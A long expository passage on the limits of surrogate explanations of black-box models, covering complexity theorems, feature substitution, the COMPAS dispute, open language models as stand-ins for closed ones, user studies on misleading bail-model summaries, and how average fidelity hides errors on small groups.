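Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of readability. A one-line program can compute parity for any number of features, although a decision tree for the same function is huge. For other functions, the shortest program may be too dense for anyone to follow.

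The theorem also does not establish how many inputs the summary gets wrong, or which ones. It would still hold if the summary got only one input in a billion wrong. If the complicated part of a model affects only inputs that never occur, a much shorter summary can have 100% fidelity on the actual population. Rao also states that the average error must be above zero for any population, but this case is a counterexample.

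*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no single simplifying explanation can stay faithful under every distribution of inputs. The income rule's fidelity is 0% for a population of only young part-time workers with good incomes.

One of Rao's theorems overstates how often a short explanation must be wrong when a black box assigns a random "yes" or "no" to each of the 2^n combinations of n features. According to the theorem, almost any explanation noticeably shorter than 2^n bits will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But with ten features there are 1,024 inputs, and a summary that stores the answers for 768 of them and guesses "yes" for the rest will be wrong on only about an eighth. Rao's counting argument works only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits, or roughly 185 bits in this example. Even then, it applies to a random black box, and a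 useful lending model is far from random.

### More features and smaller neighbourhoods

Rao's results on the number of features concern numerical outputs that change by at most L per unit of distance, where each of the d features runs from 0 to 1. To build a summary with an error of at most δ, Rao divides the space into equal cubes and stores one output value for each. This requires dividing each feature's range into at least L√d/(2δ) equal intervals. If L is 1 and δ is 0.1, two features require 64 cubes, four require 10,000 and ten require about 1.1 trillion.

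Rao concludes that the size of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, but the construction shows only that a summary of this size is sufficient. The average of all the features satisfies the same smoothness condition and needs just one coefficient per feature. Rao also gives a lower bound on the error of a k-bit explanation, meant to confirm the exponential growth. Solving it for k gives roughly d × log₂(L/δ), which grows only in proportion to the number of features, d, and comes to about 33 bits for ten features. Even this bound fails for a black box that always outputs the same number.

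A different argument does prove exponential growth for the hardest models. Dividing the range of each of ten features into four makes about a million cubes. If the output can either rise or dip by 0.125 at the centre of each cube, every pattern of rises and dips is a different model, and no summary can be within 0.1 of two of them. Each pattern therefore needs its own summary, so some of these models need a summary of about a million bits. The argument doesn't establish whether a particular lender's model is anywhere near this hard. Rao also points out that real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features, which makes much smaller summaries possible.

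Rao correctly argues that, at any given complexity, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in its neighbourhood as the best global explanation is in the worst case, because the global explanation could also be used locally. Rao also makes the more doubtful claim that a local explanation needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits for a neighbourhood of radius r, with no exponential growth in the number of features.

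For a very small neighbourhood, the proof uses a constant, the output at the central point, which is close enough to the output everywhere nearby. This constant is accurate, but an applicant cannot learn from it which features mattered. For a larger neighbourhood, the proof divides the region into small balls and uses a program that returns the right value for each. The proof does not count the bits needed to store those values, and the number of balls, like the number of cubes, can grow exponentially with the number of features.

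### What follows for regulation

Rao uses these results to argue that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error at once. The proof assumes that people can understand explanations only up to some complexity limit. A model above that limit must differ from any understandable explanation on some input. Rao adds that the error stops being negligible as the model grows more complex.

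The last step does not follow. Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible change to a single output, and it stays the same however complex the model becomes. For a yes-or-no model, a wrong output on one input already gives the largest possible worst-case error. If "negligible" means no errors at all, the conclusion restates the complexity gap theorem. If it means a fidelity of 99.9%, Rao has not shown that the three goals conflict.

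Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself, because Rao reads it as requiring a high-risk system to stay accurate while being transparent enough for users to interpret its output. But the theorem rules out only a much simpler summary that is right for every input, and a regulator could accept many other things as meeting the requirement. Rao more convincingly recommends that a rule requiring explanations specify both how complex they may be and how much error is acceptable.

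Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that takes the model's performance into account. They show that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They treat shortness as necessary for interpretability, since people can read and remember only so much. Their inequality, leaving out small terms, is

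explanation length + average surprise ≥ average complexity of the correct output, given the input

A model's surprise is the number of extra bits needed to identify the correct output once the model's probabilities are known, so a good model has little of it. A completely faithful explanation lets a reader reconstruct those probabilities and, with the extra bits, recover the correct output. The explanation and the extra bits together therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest description of that output. If the output is complex and the model predicts it well, the explanation has to be long.

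Suzuki and Wang conclude that governance should be based on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They regard surrogates as one legitimate way to do this. Their inequality restricts explanations mainly for systems with long outputs, such as text or images. A decision to approve or refuse a loan takes only one bit to describe, so for a single decision the inequality places almost no limit on how short a perfect explanation of the lender's model could be.

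## Why matching predictions does not reveal which features a model uses

A short summary can match a model's predictions on every case in the data and still include features the model does not use. Suppose all 50 of the lender's young part-time applicants have a student bank account and no other applicant does. The auditor could then write "approve if income is at least 40,000, unless the applicant has a student account". This rule matches the model's decisions on all 1,000 applicants, as does the rule about age and part-time work, but account type has no effect on the model's decisions.

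Such a summary replaces a feature that the model uses with a correlated one, which is called feature substitution. A 23-year-old part-time worker with a good income might close the account in the hope of getting a loan, but the lender would still refuse because its model uses age. A reader who objects to lenders using age would not learn from the summary that this lender does.

### A perfect match with the wrong feature

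In Lakkaraju and Bastani's theory, readers expect a model to use desired features and omit prohibited ones, and don't mind whether it uses ambivalent ones. An explanation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani assume that readers trust a black box when its explanation is acceptable and has an infidelity no greater than a tolerance, ε₊. They call such an explanation "potentially misleading" if the black box itself omits a desired feature or uses a prohibited one.

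Their Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation with perfect fidelity can be potentially misleading. The proof is a single example with a desired feature x₁ and a prohibited feature x₂. The values of x₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and x₂ always equals x₁.

black box: output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

summary: output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

The two features are equal in every case, so the surrogate's outputs match the model's and fidelity is 100%. Testing on held-out data from the same population cannot reveal that the surrogate uses a different feature from the model, because the two features are equal there as well.

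An input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 exposes the difference, because the summary outputs 1 and the black box outputs 0. Suppose the population changes so that the correlation between the features falls to ρ, while each feature still follows the same bell curve. If the features are jointly normal, the summary and the black box disagree in a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of cases.

| Correlation between the features | Fidelity of the same summary |
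|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0 | 50% |

A summary that equals the black box on every possible combination of feature values cannot omit a feature that can change the black box's output, because changing that feature must change the summary's output too. But the stricter standard in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* requires equality only within a "domain of interest". The summary in Theorem 3.1 meets this standard if the auditor restricts the domain to combinations that occur in practice. If the auditor includes all combinations, many of the test cases may describe people who could not exist.

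*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) uses adversarial training to build explanations that stay accurate when the mix of inputs changes, and reports that they are far more robust to such changes than explanations from other methods. This would help with substitution only if the changes used in training include cases where the two features differ.

### When a misleading summary exists

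Features in real data are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.2 allows for imperfect substitutes. In the table, L(F, G) is the share of cases on which F and G give different predictions, and B is the black box.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L(E, B) | Infidelity of E, the best summary of B when the summary may use any feature |
| ε_R = L(B₊, B) | Restriction error: how often B disagrees with B₊, the best model that follows the rules about features |
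| ε_A = L(E₊, B₊) − L(E′, B₊) | Acceptable relative error: the extra infidelity of E₊, the best acceptable summary of B₊, compared with E′, the best summary of B₊ using any feature |
| ε₊ | The highest infidelity that readers tolerate |

If B is untrustworthy and L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊, then E₊ is potentially misleading. Lakkaraju and Bastani reverse the subtraction in ε_A, which would make ε_A zero or negative, but the theorem holds with the order given here.

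The proof relies on the fact that two models can disagree on a case only if at least one of them also disagrees with any third model. This gives

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + ε_R = L(E′, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R

E′ is the best summary of B₊, so L(E′, B₊) ≤ L(E, B₊). L(E, B₊) is in turn at most L(E, B) + ε_R, which adds the restriction error a second time. E₊ therefore disagrees with the black box on at most a fraction L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A of cases.

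In the lender example, age is the prohibited feature and income is the desired one. Suppose this time that nothing else in the data can stand in for age, so the best model without it is the income rule. That rule disagrees with the lender's model on 3% of applicants, so ε_R is 3%. The other two errors are zero because small trees describe both models exactly. The theorem guarantees a misleading summary for any reader who tolerates 6% infidelity. The income rule is already a misleading summary with only 3% infidelity, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

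The restriction error can be small because the prohibited feature changes few decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that it can also be small because the permitted features together may reveal the prohibited one, as a zip code may reveal race. This becomes more likely as a dataset records more about each person.

They also expect ε_A to be small, since a summary of a model that does not use race should not need race. This expectation can fail when the substitute is complicated. Suppose a black box outputs "yes" whenever a prohibited feature is true, and this feature is the parity of ten permitted features whose combinations are all equally likely. The restriction error is zero. But an acceptable tree of depth less than ten does no better than chance, while one split on the prohibited feature summarizes the model perfectly, so ε_A is 50%. Keeping summaries short therefore gives some protection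 against complicated substitutes, but none against a simple one like the student account.

Both theorems assume that readers judge a model by the features in its summary. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students supports this assumption.

### Hidden features and unequal outcomes

A summary can leave out the model's use of age and still show the effects. Suppose 200 of the lender's applicants are under 25, and half of them have incomes of at least 40,000. The model approves 70 of these 200, or 35%, and 500 of the 800 older applicants, or 62.5%. The parity gap, the difference between the two approval rates, is 27.5 percentage points.

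The student-account summary approves the same people, so it has the same gap. Perfect fidelity preserves any statistic that depends only on the outputs for those people and on facts about them, including each group's error rate once the lender knows who repaid. To calculate the gap, a reader needs the applicants' ages and account types as well as the rules. The match is guaranteed only for these 1,000 people and only at perfect fidelity. The income rule, which has 97% fidelity, has a gap of only 12.5 points.

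A gap in outcomes does not establish which features a model uses either. A lender that applied only the income rule would still approve young people less often, because they earn less. A lender that refused anyone with a student account would have the full 27.5-point gap without using age.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Correlated features can also make a model appear to use a protected attribute when it does not. This possibility is central to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its owner, Northpointe, calculates the scores from criminal records and a long questionnaire, and keeps the formula secret.

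*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica, examined scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one above low risk. The inputs were race, gender, age group, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. COMPAS could not have used the last of these. ProPublica was testing for a link between race and the scores, not trying to summarise COMPAS, but the regression was still a simple model of a black box's outputs.

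ProPublica's formula had a coefficient of 0.477 for black defendants. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no previous offences, a felony charge and no later offence, the formula gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical black man, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher, as ProPublica reported.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica's regression does not show that COMPAS depends on race. Their first objection is that the regression divided age into only three groups. They looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people whose criminal history adds nothing to it. These scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year up to 50, and more slowly after that. By this estimate, age alone puts the raw scores of a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old about 0.78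 apart, but the regression put both in the same age group. Race is correlated with age in the data, so the race coefficient may have absorbed some of the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues' second objection is that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it. They subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and used four methods to predict the rest, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error by only about 2% to 3%. On the general score, the most accurate method's typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506.

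This result weakens ProPublica's inference, but it cannot show that COMPAS does not depend on race. If age and criminal history can act as proxies for race, a model without race could nearly match COMPAS even if COMPAS did depend on race. Rudin and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify this. Their models explained the remaining scores poorly and lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, including one on how hard it is to find a job paying above the minimum wage. If the answers are correlated with race, race could be a proxy for them in a regression.

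ProPublica does not appear to have replied to this paper. It had earlier defended the regression against Northpointe, explaining that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores that age, gender and criminal history could not explain. This is a weaker claim than saying that COMPAS uses race, but it still requires an adequate adjustment for age.

Rudin and colleagues had pointed out that Northpointe's scores do not fit an equation in its user guide, which simply multiplies age by a weight. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they quote Northpointe as calling the equation an informal description and saying that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that their conjecture about age may be right. Northpointe also objected that their tests "without age" still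 included age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had found no sign that the scores depended on that variable.

The dispute does not affect another of ProPublica's findings, which came from comparing COMPAS's own ratings with later criminal records and so did not require a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Rudin and colleagues respond that a simple model based only on age is just as unfair by this measure. Their response is a reason not to infer from the gap that COMPAS uses race, but it does not change the gap itself.

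### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Companies offer many language models only through an interface that returns text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely words. Researchers who want to study how such a model works often examine an open one instead and hope that their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested when this is justified. Their open models raise the same question as global surrogates do, which is whether models that give the same answers rely on the same parts of the input. They are not global surrogates in the usual sense, however, because they are neither small nor trained to imitate the closed models.

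For a yes-or-no question, Chlenski and colleagues take the logarithm of the model's probability for "yes" minus that for "no". This log-odds score is positive if the model favours "yes", and it is further from zero the more confident the model is. They then delete one sentence from the prompt and record how much the score changes, which is the sentence's attribution. Two models might both score 3 on a question, but one might drop to 0.5 without the second sentence and the other only without the fourth. The study's two main measures are

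prediction fidelity = r² between the two models' log-odds, across prompts

attribution fidelity = r² between the two models' attributions, across deleted pieces of text

where r² is the squared correlation. Chlenski and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives the median pair. The scores for ANLI and RACE, which have more than two possible answers, come from a related measure and are comparable only within a row.

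| Test | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words instead of sentences | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande: choosing the word that fits a gap | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI: whether one text follows from another (three rounds) | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE: multiple-choice reading questions | 0.791 | 0.334 |

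Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for every pair on BoolQ with sentence deletions, and in 360 of 385 comparisons across all tests. Random noise does not explain the low agreement on BoolQ, because repeated sampling put the highest achievable score at 0.913 or more. Shuffled attributions scored 0.175.

However, the difference between the two columns exaggerates how much the models' reasons differ. Suppose two models score +2 on average when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", and their scores vary around these averages independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Their r² across all questions is 0.64, even though their scores are uncorrelated among questions with the same answer. Attributions are differences between two scores for the same question, so their r² isn't inflated in this way.

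Chlenski and colleagues analysed the questions separately by correct answer. Prediction fidelity was 0.498 for one answer and 0.407 for the other, while attribution fidelity was 0.428 and 0.429. On questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity, at 0.559 and 0.508 against 0.214 and 0.197. These are r² values, so even on those questions one model's attributions left almost half the variation in the other's unexplained.

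Similar internals were also a poor guide to which features a model uses. On BoolQ, the open models' attention patterns, which record how strongly a model weights each part of the text, agreed closely when averaged within each model (median r² = 0.904). But one model's attention barely predicted another model's attributions (median r² = 0.002).

The averages also hide cases where a stand-in works well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence in each passage that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the other prompts it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where its picks were reliable.

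These results cover older models and tasks with a fixed set of answers. The study left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because the necessary probabilities are not available for them. Deleting a sentence can also make a prompt unnatural, which may change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content. Chlenski and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses a stand-in to explain another model report both measures. Calculating attribution fidelity requires deleting text from the closed model's prompts, which already shows what its answers to those prompts depend on. The stand-in is therefore useful mainly for prompts that nobody has tested this way, and for studying internals.

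*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared several surrogates of a computer simulation using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. Surrogates with more similar predictions also had more similar SHAP values. The paper argues that several different kinds of model are unlikely to converge on the same false pattern. But these SHAP values came from the surrogates, and the paper acknowledges that they should ideally come from the simulator itself. If two inputs had always moved together in the training runs, every surrogate could have credited the wrong one and still agreed with the others.

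## An experiment on bail decisions in which accurate summaries misled readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people would trust a model they would otherwise object to if its summary left out the prohibited features. They built a bail model that used race and gender, showed law students either the model or a summary of it, and asked the students whether they would deploy the model.

### The model and its summaries

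After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. The judge should release only people who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom several state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records have 37 features covering demographics, family life, income, housing, the current charge and criminal history. A defendant who fled or committed a new crime after release counts as "risky".

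The 47 participants were law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with it. In a first survey, they marked which of the 37 features a bail model should use and which it should omit. Race and gender were clearly the top choices to omit. The students most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

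Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students most wanted. Its rules use criminal history only for defendants who are not African American. For African American defendants, they use rent, gender, partner, education, age, children and wages. One rule labels an African American man risky if he does not pay rent. The model predicted the outcome correctly for 83.28% of held-out defendants. It has only six rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and find out what they thought of it when they knew how it worked.

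They used MUSE to write three summaries of this model, two of which were required to leave out race and gender. The most persuasive summary sorts defendants by the seriousness of the charge and the number of earlier arrests. For example, it labels people charged with a felony as risky if they have been arrested before and have failed to appear in court. It disagreed with the model on only about 140 of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the held-out quarter of the data.

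### How many students trusted the model

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw the model or one of the summaries, chosen at random, and had unlimited time. The instructions warned them that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The students then answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and explained their choice.

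| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Not shown | 100% | 9.1% | 0% to 41% |
| Summary with both kinds of feature | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% | 0% to 45% |
| Summary with neither | Not shown | Not shown | 97.3% | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Summary with only the desired features | Not shown | Shown | 98.2% | 88% | 47% to 100% |

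The intervals in the last column are not from the paper, which does not report group sizes. The percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 7 out of 8. These groups add up to 39 students instead of 41, so at least one of these sizes must be slightly off, but each group had about ten people.

With groups this small, the individual percentages are very uncertain. The paper's headline result is that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last summary as after seeing the model itself. But if one more student had trusted the model after seeing the model itself, this ratio would have halved.

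The evidence for the main contrast is much stronger. On the counts above, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 14 of the 18 who did not see them. If the features shown had no effect on trust, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 experiments. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

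There is little evidence that the desired features mattered. The difference between 7 out of 10 and 7 out of 8 could easily be due to chance, and adding the desired features to a summary that showed race and gender did not noticeably help. These results fit only half of Lakkaraju and Bastani's theory. The theory also says that readers reject a summary that lacks the features they want, but most students accepted the summary that showed neither the desired features nor race and gender.

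The experiment also had no fair model for comparison. The students who trusted the biased model could not tell from their summary that it used race, and their answer would have been reasonable if the summary had described a fair model. The results therefore show that omitting race and gender from an accurate summary can lead readers to approve a model they would otherwise reject, but not how well readers can tell fair models from unfair ones when they have better information.

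The experiment's design may have made the effect larger than it would be in practice. The students had recently taken a survey about which features to prohibit, so race and gender were probably on their minds. The question described the summary as the work of "state-of-the-art ML", which may have encouraged trust. A court buying a bail system could also ask for test results or talk to the vendor, whereas the students had to decide from one page of rules. The students were not judges, and they all assessed the same artificial model.

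### Letting readers ask about race

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the other six students an interactive version of MUSE. A user could ask how the model treats defendants of different races or genders, and MUSE would return a summary that grouped defendants by those features. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, which is close to the rate among students who saw the model itself.

With six people, the 95% interval for the share who trusted the model runs from less than 1% to 64%. The observed share is still lower than in the group that saw a summary without race and gender, where 14 out of 18 trusted the model. A difference at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. But nobody explored a fair model in the same way, so we can't tell from the follow-up whether interaction helps people judge models correctly or only makes them more suspicious.

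The method also relies on readers knowing what to ask. These students had already named race and gender as the features that worried them most. A reader who had never thought about part-time work would be less likely to ask about it when using the lender's summary. And the company that supplies the summary would have to allow the question and answer it honestly.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

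The students who saw no mention of race seem to have concluded that the model did not use it, although the rules did not establish this. People make similar mistakes with explanations that nobody has manipulated. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The two models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, predicted the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven health measurements. Both were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate.

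Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Each explanation gave enough information to judge only one of its two statements. For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance can show that glucose matters most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement that the explanation settles |
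|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Chart of overall feature importance | 68% |
| Example of a change that would reverse the prediction | 53% |
| The model's formula or tree | 50% |

When an explanation did not settle whether a statement was true, people did best with the example of a change, but only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer". Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. People did significantly worse with the other explanations, at roughly 20% to 27% by the paper's regression estimates. Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a survey question to have a definite answer. However, those who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were also more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

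People who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at recognising what was missing. The two easiest explanations to understand, the map and the importance chart, were also among those people most often over-interpreted. A short, clear summary may therefore help readers predict what a model will do without making them more careful about what the summary leaves out.

In *Explanation Navigator*, three of the researchers (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) later tried to correct such misreadings. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, people often filled the gap with assumptions about how it worked. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these assumptions.

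The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when a conclusion goes beyond an explanation, says why, and offers another explanation that answers the question. In an experiment with 316 people, it made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions for both kinds of explanation tested. These were explanations of individual predictions, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for global summaries. But the result suggests that the warning in the bail experiment would be more useful if it stated the consequence directly. Readers told that "these rules are only correlational" have to work out for themselves that the model may use race even though the rules do not mention it.

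### Noticing bias and acting on it

Nobody appears to have repeated the bail experiment with a larger group. The closest recent parallel is *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), which used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Its predictions were right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

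The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates along with the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates as well. The information was all correct but did not reveal the model's rule.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender in their written answers, a higher share than in the other groups, but no participant in any group fully worked out the rule. The extra information did not significantly change ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics, but it made the model seem fairer on race. Correll and colleagues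 did not use a surrogate. A one-line summary of their model would have revealed its whole rule, so their result is about how a lot of accurate detail can reassure people when the important fact is missing.

Even when an explanation reveals bias, people may not act on it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people predicted whether borrowers would repay small loans, with advice from a model that was biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the borrower's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender. The explanations showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction.

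Explanations that showed gender made people more likely to call the model unfair, but those that showed the university did not. This supports the finding from the bail experiment that readers look for the name of a prohibited feature. Yet in both cases, seeing explanations rather than only the model's predictions led people to predict that fewer women would repay, even when they noticed the gender bias. A student who says "no" to deploying a biased bail model might therefore still follow its advice if a court adopted it.

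Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Among participants who had explanations based on the university, these disclosures raised awareness of the unfairness and led to fairer decisions. Among those without explanations, disclosing both facts raised awareness but did not significantly change the gap between men and women in their decisions. Participants apparently needed to know both that the model was biased and how the bias affected the applicant they were judging.

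In studies with 818 people, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*) found that those who better understood explanations of biased loan models trusted the models less, largely because they perceived more bias. Making a model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the explanation's design so that people perceived less bias also raised trust, by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was just as biased as before.

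Most of this evidence comes from explanations of individual predictions. *Explaining Models* (2019) compared two local and two global styles of explanation and found that the local ones were better at revealing when a model had treated particular people unfairly. Global summaries may therefore make such cases harder to notice, even when nobody is trying to mislead readers.

Another option is to report the bias directly instead of expecting people to infer it from rules. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when given AI recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were deliberately balanced, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally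 fairer than the recommendations alone did. The bias figures in the charts were also randomly generated, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to measurements of a real model.

### Whether a fidelity score would help

The students appear to have seen each summary's fidelity score. All the scores were between 97.3% and 100%, so Lakkaraju and Bastani could attribute the differences in trust to the features shown. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what effect the scores had.

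Few other studies have examined this. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) reviewed 21 experiments on trust and found only two that varied the fidelity of explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested nine combinations of accuracy and fidelity. Low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a model with medium accuracy, while high-fidelity ones did not. The model's accuracy had the largest effect on trust. However, varying an explanation's fidelity is not the same as telling readers how faithful it is.

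The best recent evidence on displaying a score concerns a different kind of explanation. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about an image. Participants saw the model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image. Some also saw a score for the explanation. The score reflected both how many of the explanation's visual details a second AI model could confirm and how well the explanation ruled out other answers.

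On one set of questions, this score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Randomly chosen scores did not help as much, and changing the score's name made little difference. People made better judgements when the score was a better guide to whether the answer was correct. In the bail experiment, fidelity was not a good guide to whether a summary would mislead, since the summary that revealed the use of race scored 98.9% and the most misleading one scored 98.2%.

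## How an average score hides errors on small groups and rare cases

The income rule that summarizes the lender's model has a fidelity of 97%, but all its errors fall on one small group. The model approves none of the 50 young part-time applicants, while the summary approves 30 of them, or 60%. Both approve 570 of the other 950 applicants, which is also 60%. The parity gap between the two groups is therefore 60 percentage points for the model and zero for the summary. A reader who calculated approval rates from the summary would conclude that the lender treats the two groups alike.

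### How large a gap a faithful summary can hide

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove an exact relation between the two parity gaps. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let the signed error on each applicant be the surrogate's output minus the model's. It is +1 for a wrong approval, −1 for a wrong refusal and 0 when the two agree. Then

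surrogate's parity gap − model's parity gap = mean signed error in group 1 − mean signed error in group 2

Each surrogate output equals the model's output plus the signed error. Averaging within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore proves that the surrogate's gap between the groups equals the model's gap plus the difference in mean signed error. For the lender, the mean signed error is 0.6 among young part-time workers and zero among everyone else, which accounts for the 60 missing points.

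A limit on what a summary can hide follows from this. The size of a group's mean signed error cannot exceed the group's infidelity, because each disagreement contributes at most 1. So

difference between the parity gaps ≤ infidelity in group 1 + infidelity in group 2

Changing the output for a share d of the smaller group, and for no one in the larger group, removes a gap of size d with the fewest changes. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the population, this lowers overall fidelity by p × d. For the lender, that is 5% × 60%, or 3 percentage points. Shifting the larger group's approval rate by the same amount would change the output for more people.

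| Smaller group's share of the population | Largest parity gap that a summary with 97% fidelity can hide |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 points |
| 20% | 15 points |
| 10% | 30 points |
| 5% | 60 points |
| 3% or less | 100 points |

The second row matches the gap between the lender's applicants under 25, who are 20% of the total, and its older applicants. The income rule shrinks this gap by 15 points, from 27.5 to 12.5. The same 30 errors look much less serious when the auditor compares only age groups, because the under-25 group also includes full-time workers, whom the rule describes correctly.

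These are limits on what can happen at a given fidelity. A company that wants a fair-looking summary can search for one close to the limit, but the lender's income rule reaches the limit without anyone intending to mislead.

A surrogate can have equal fidelity for two groups and still misstate the parity gap, the difference between their approval rates. Suppose its only errors are wrongly predicting refusal for 5% of men and approval for 5% of women. Its fidelity is 95% for each group, but it misstates the gap by 10 percentage points. A surrogate can also get a group's approval rate right while being wrong about many people in the group, if its wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel out.

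### Measured gaps between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues define two measures of unequal fidelity:

maximum gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity in the worst-served group

mean gap between groups = average absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

The lender's income rule matches the model for 20 of the 50 young part-time workers, a subgroup fidelity of 40%, and for everyone else. Its maximum gap from average is 57 points and its mean gap is 60. When there are only two groups, the maximum gap equals the mean gap multiplied by the higher-fidelity group's share of the population, so it is less than half the mean gap whenever the lower-fidelity group is the majority.

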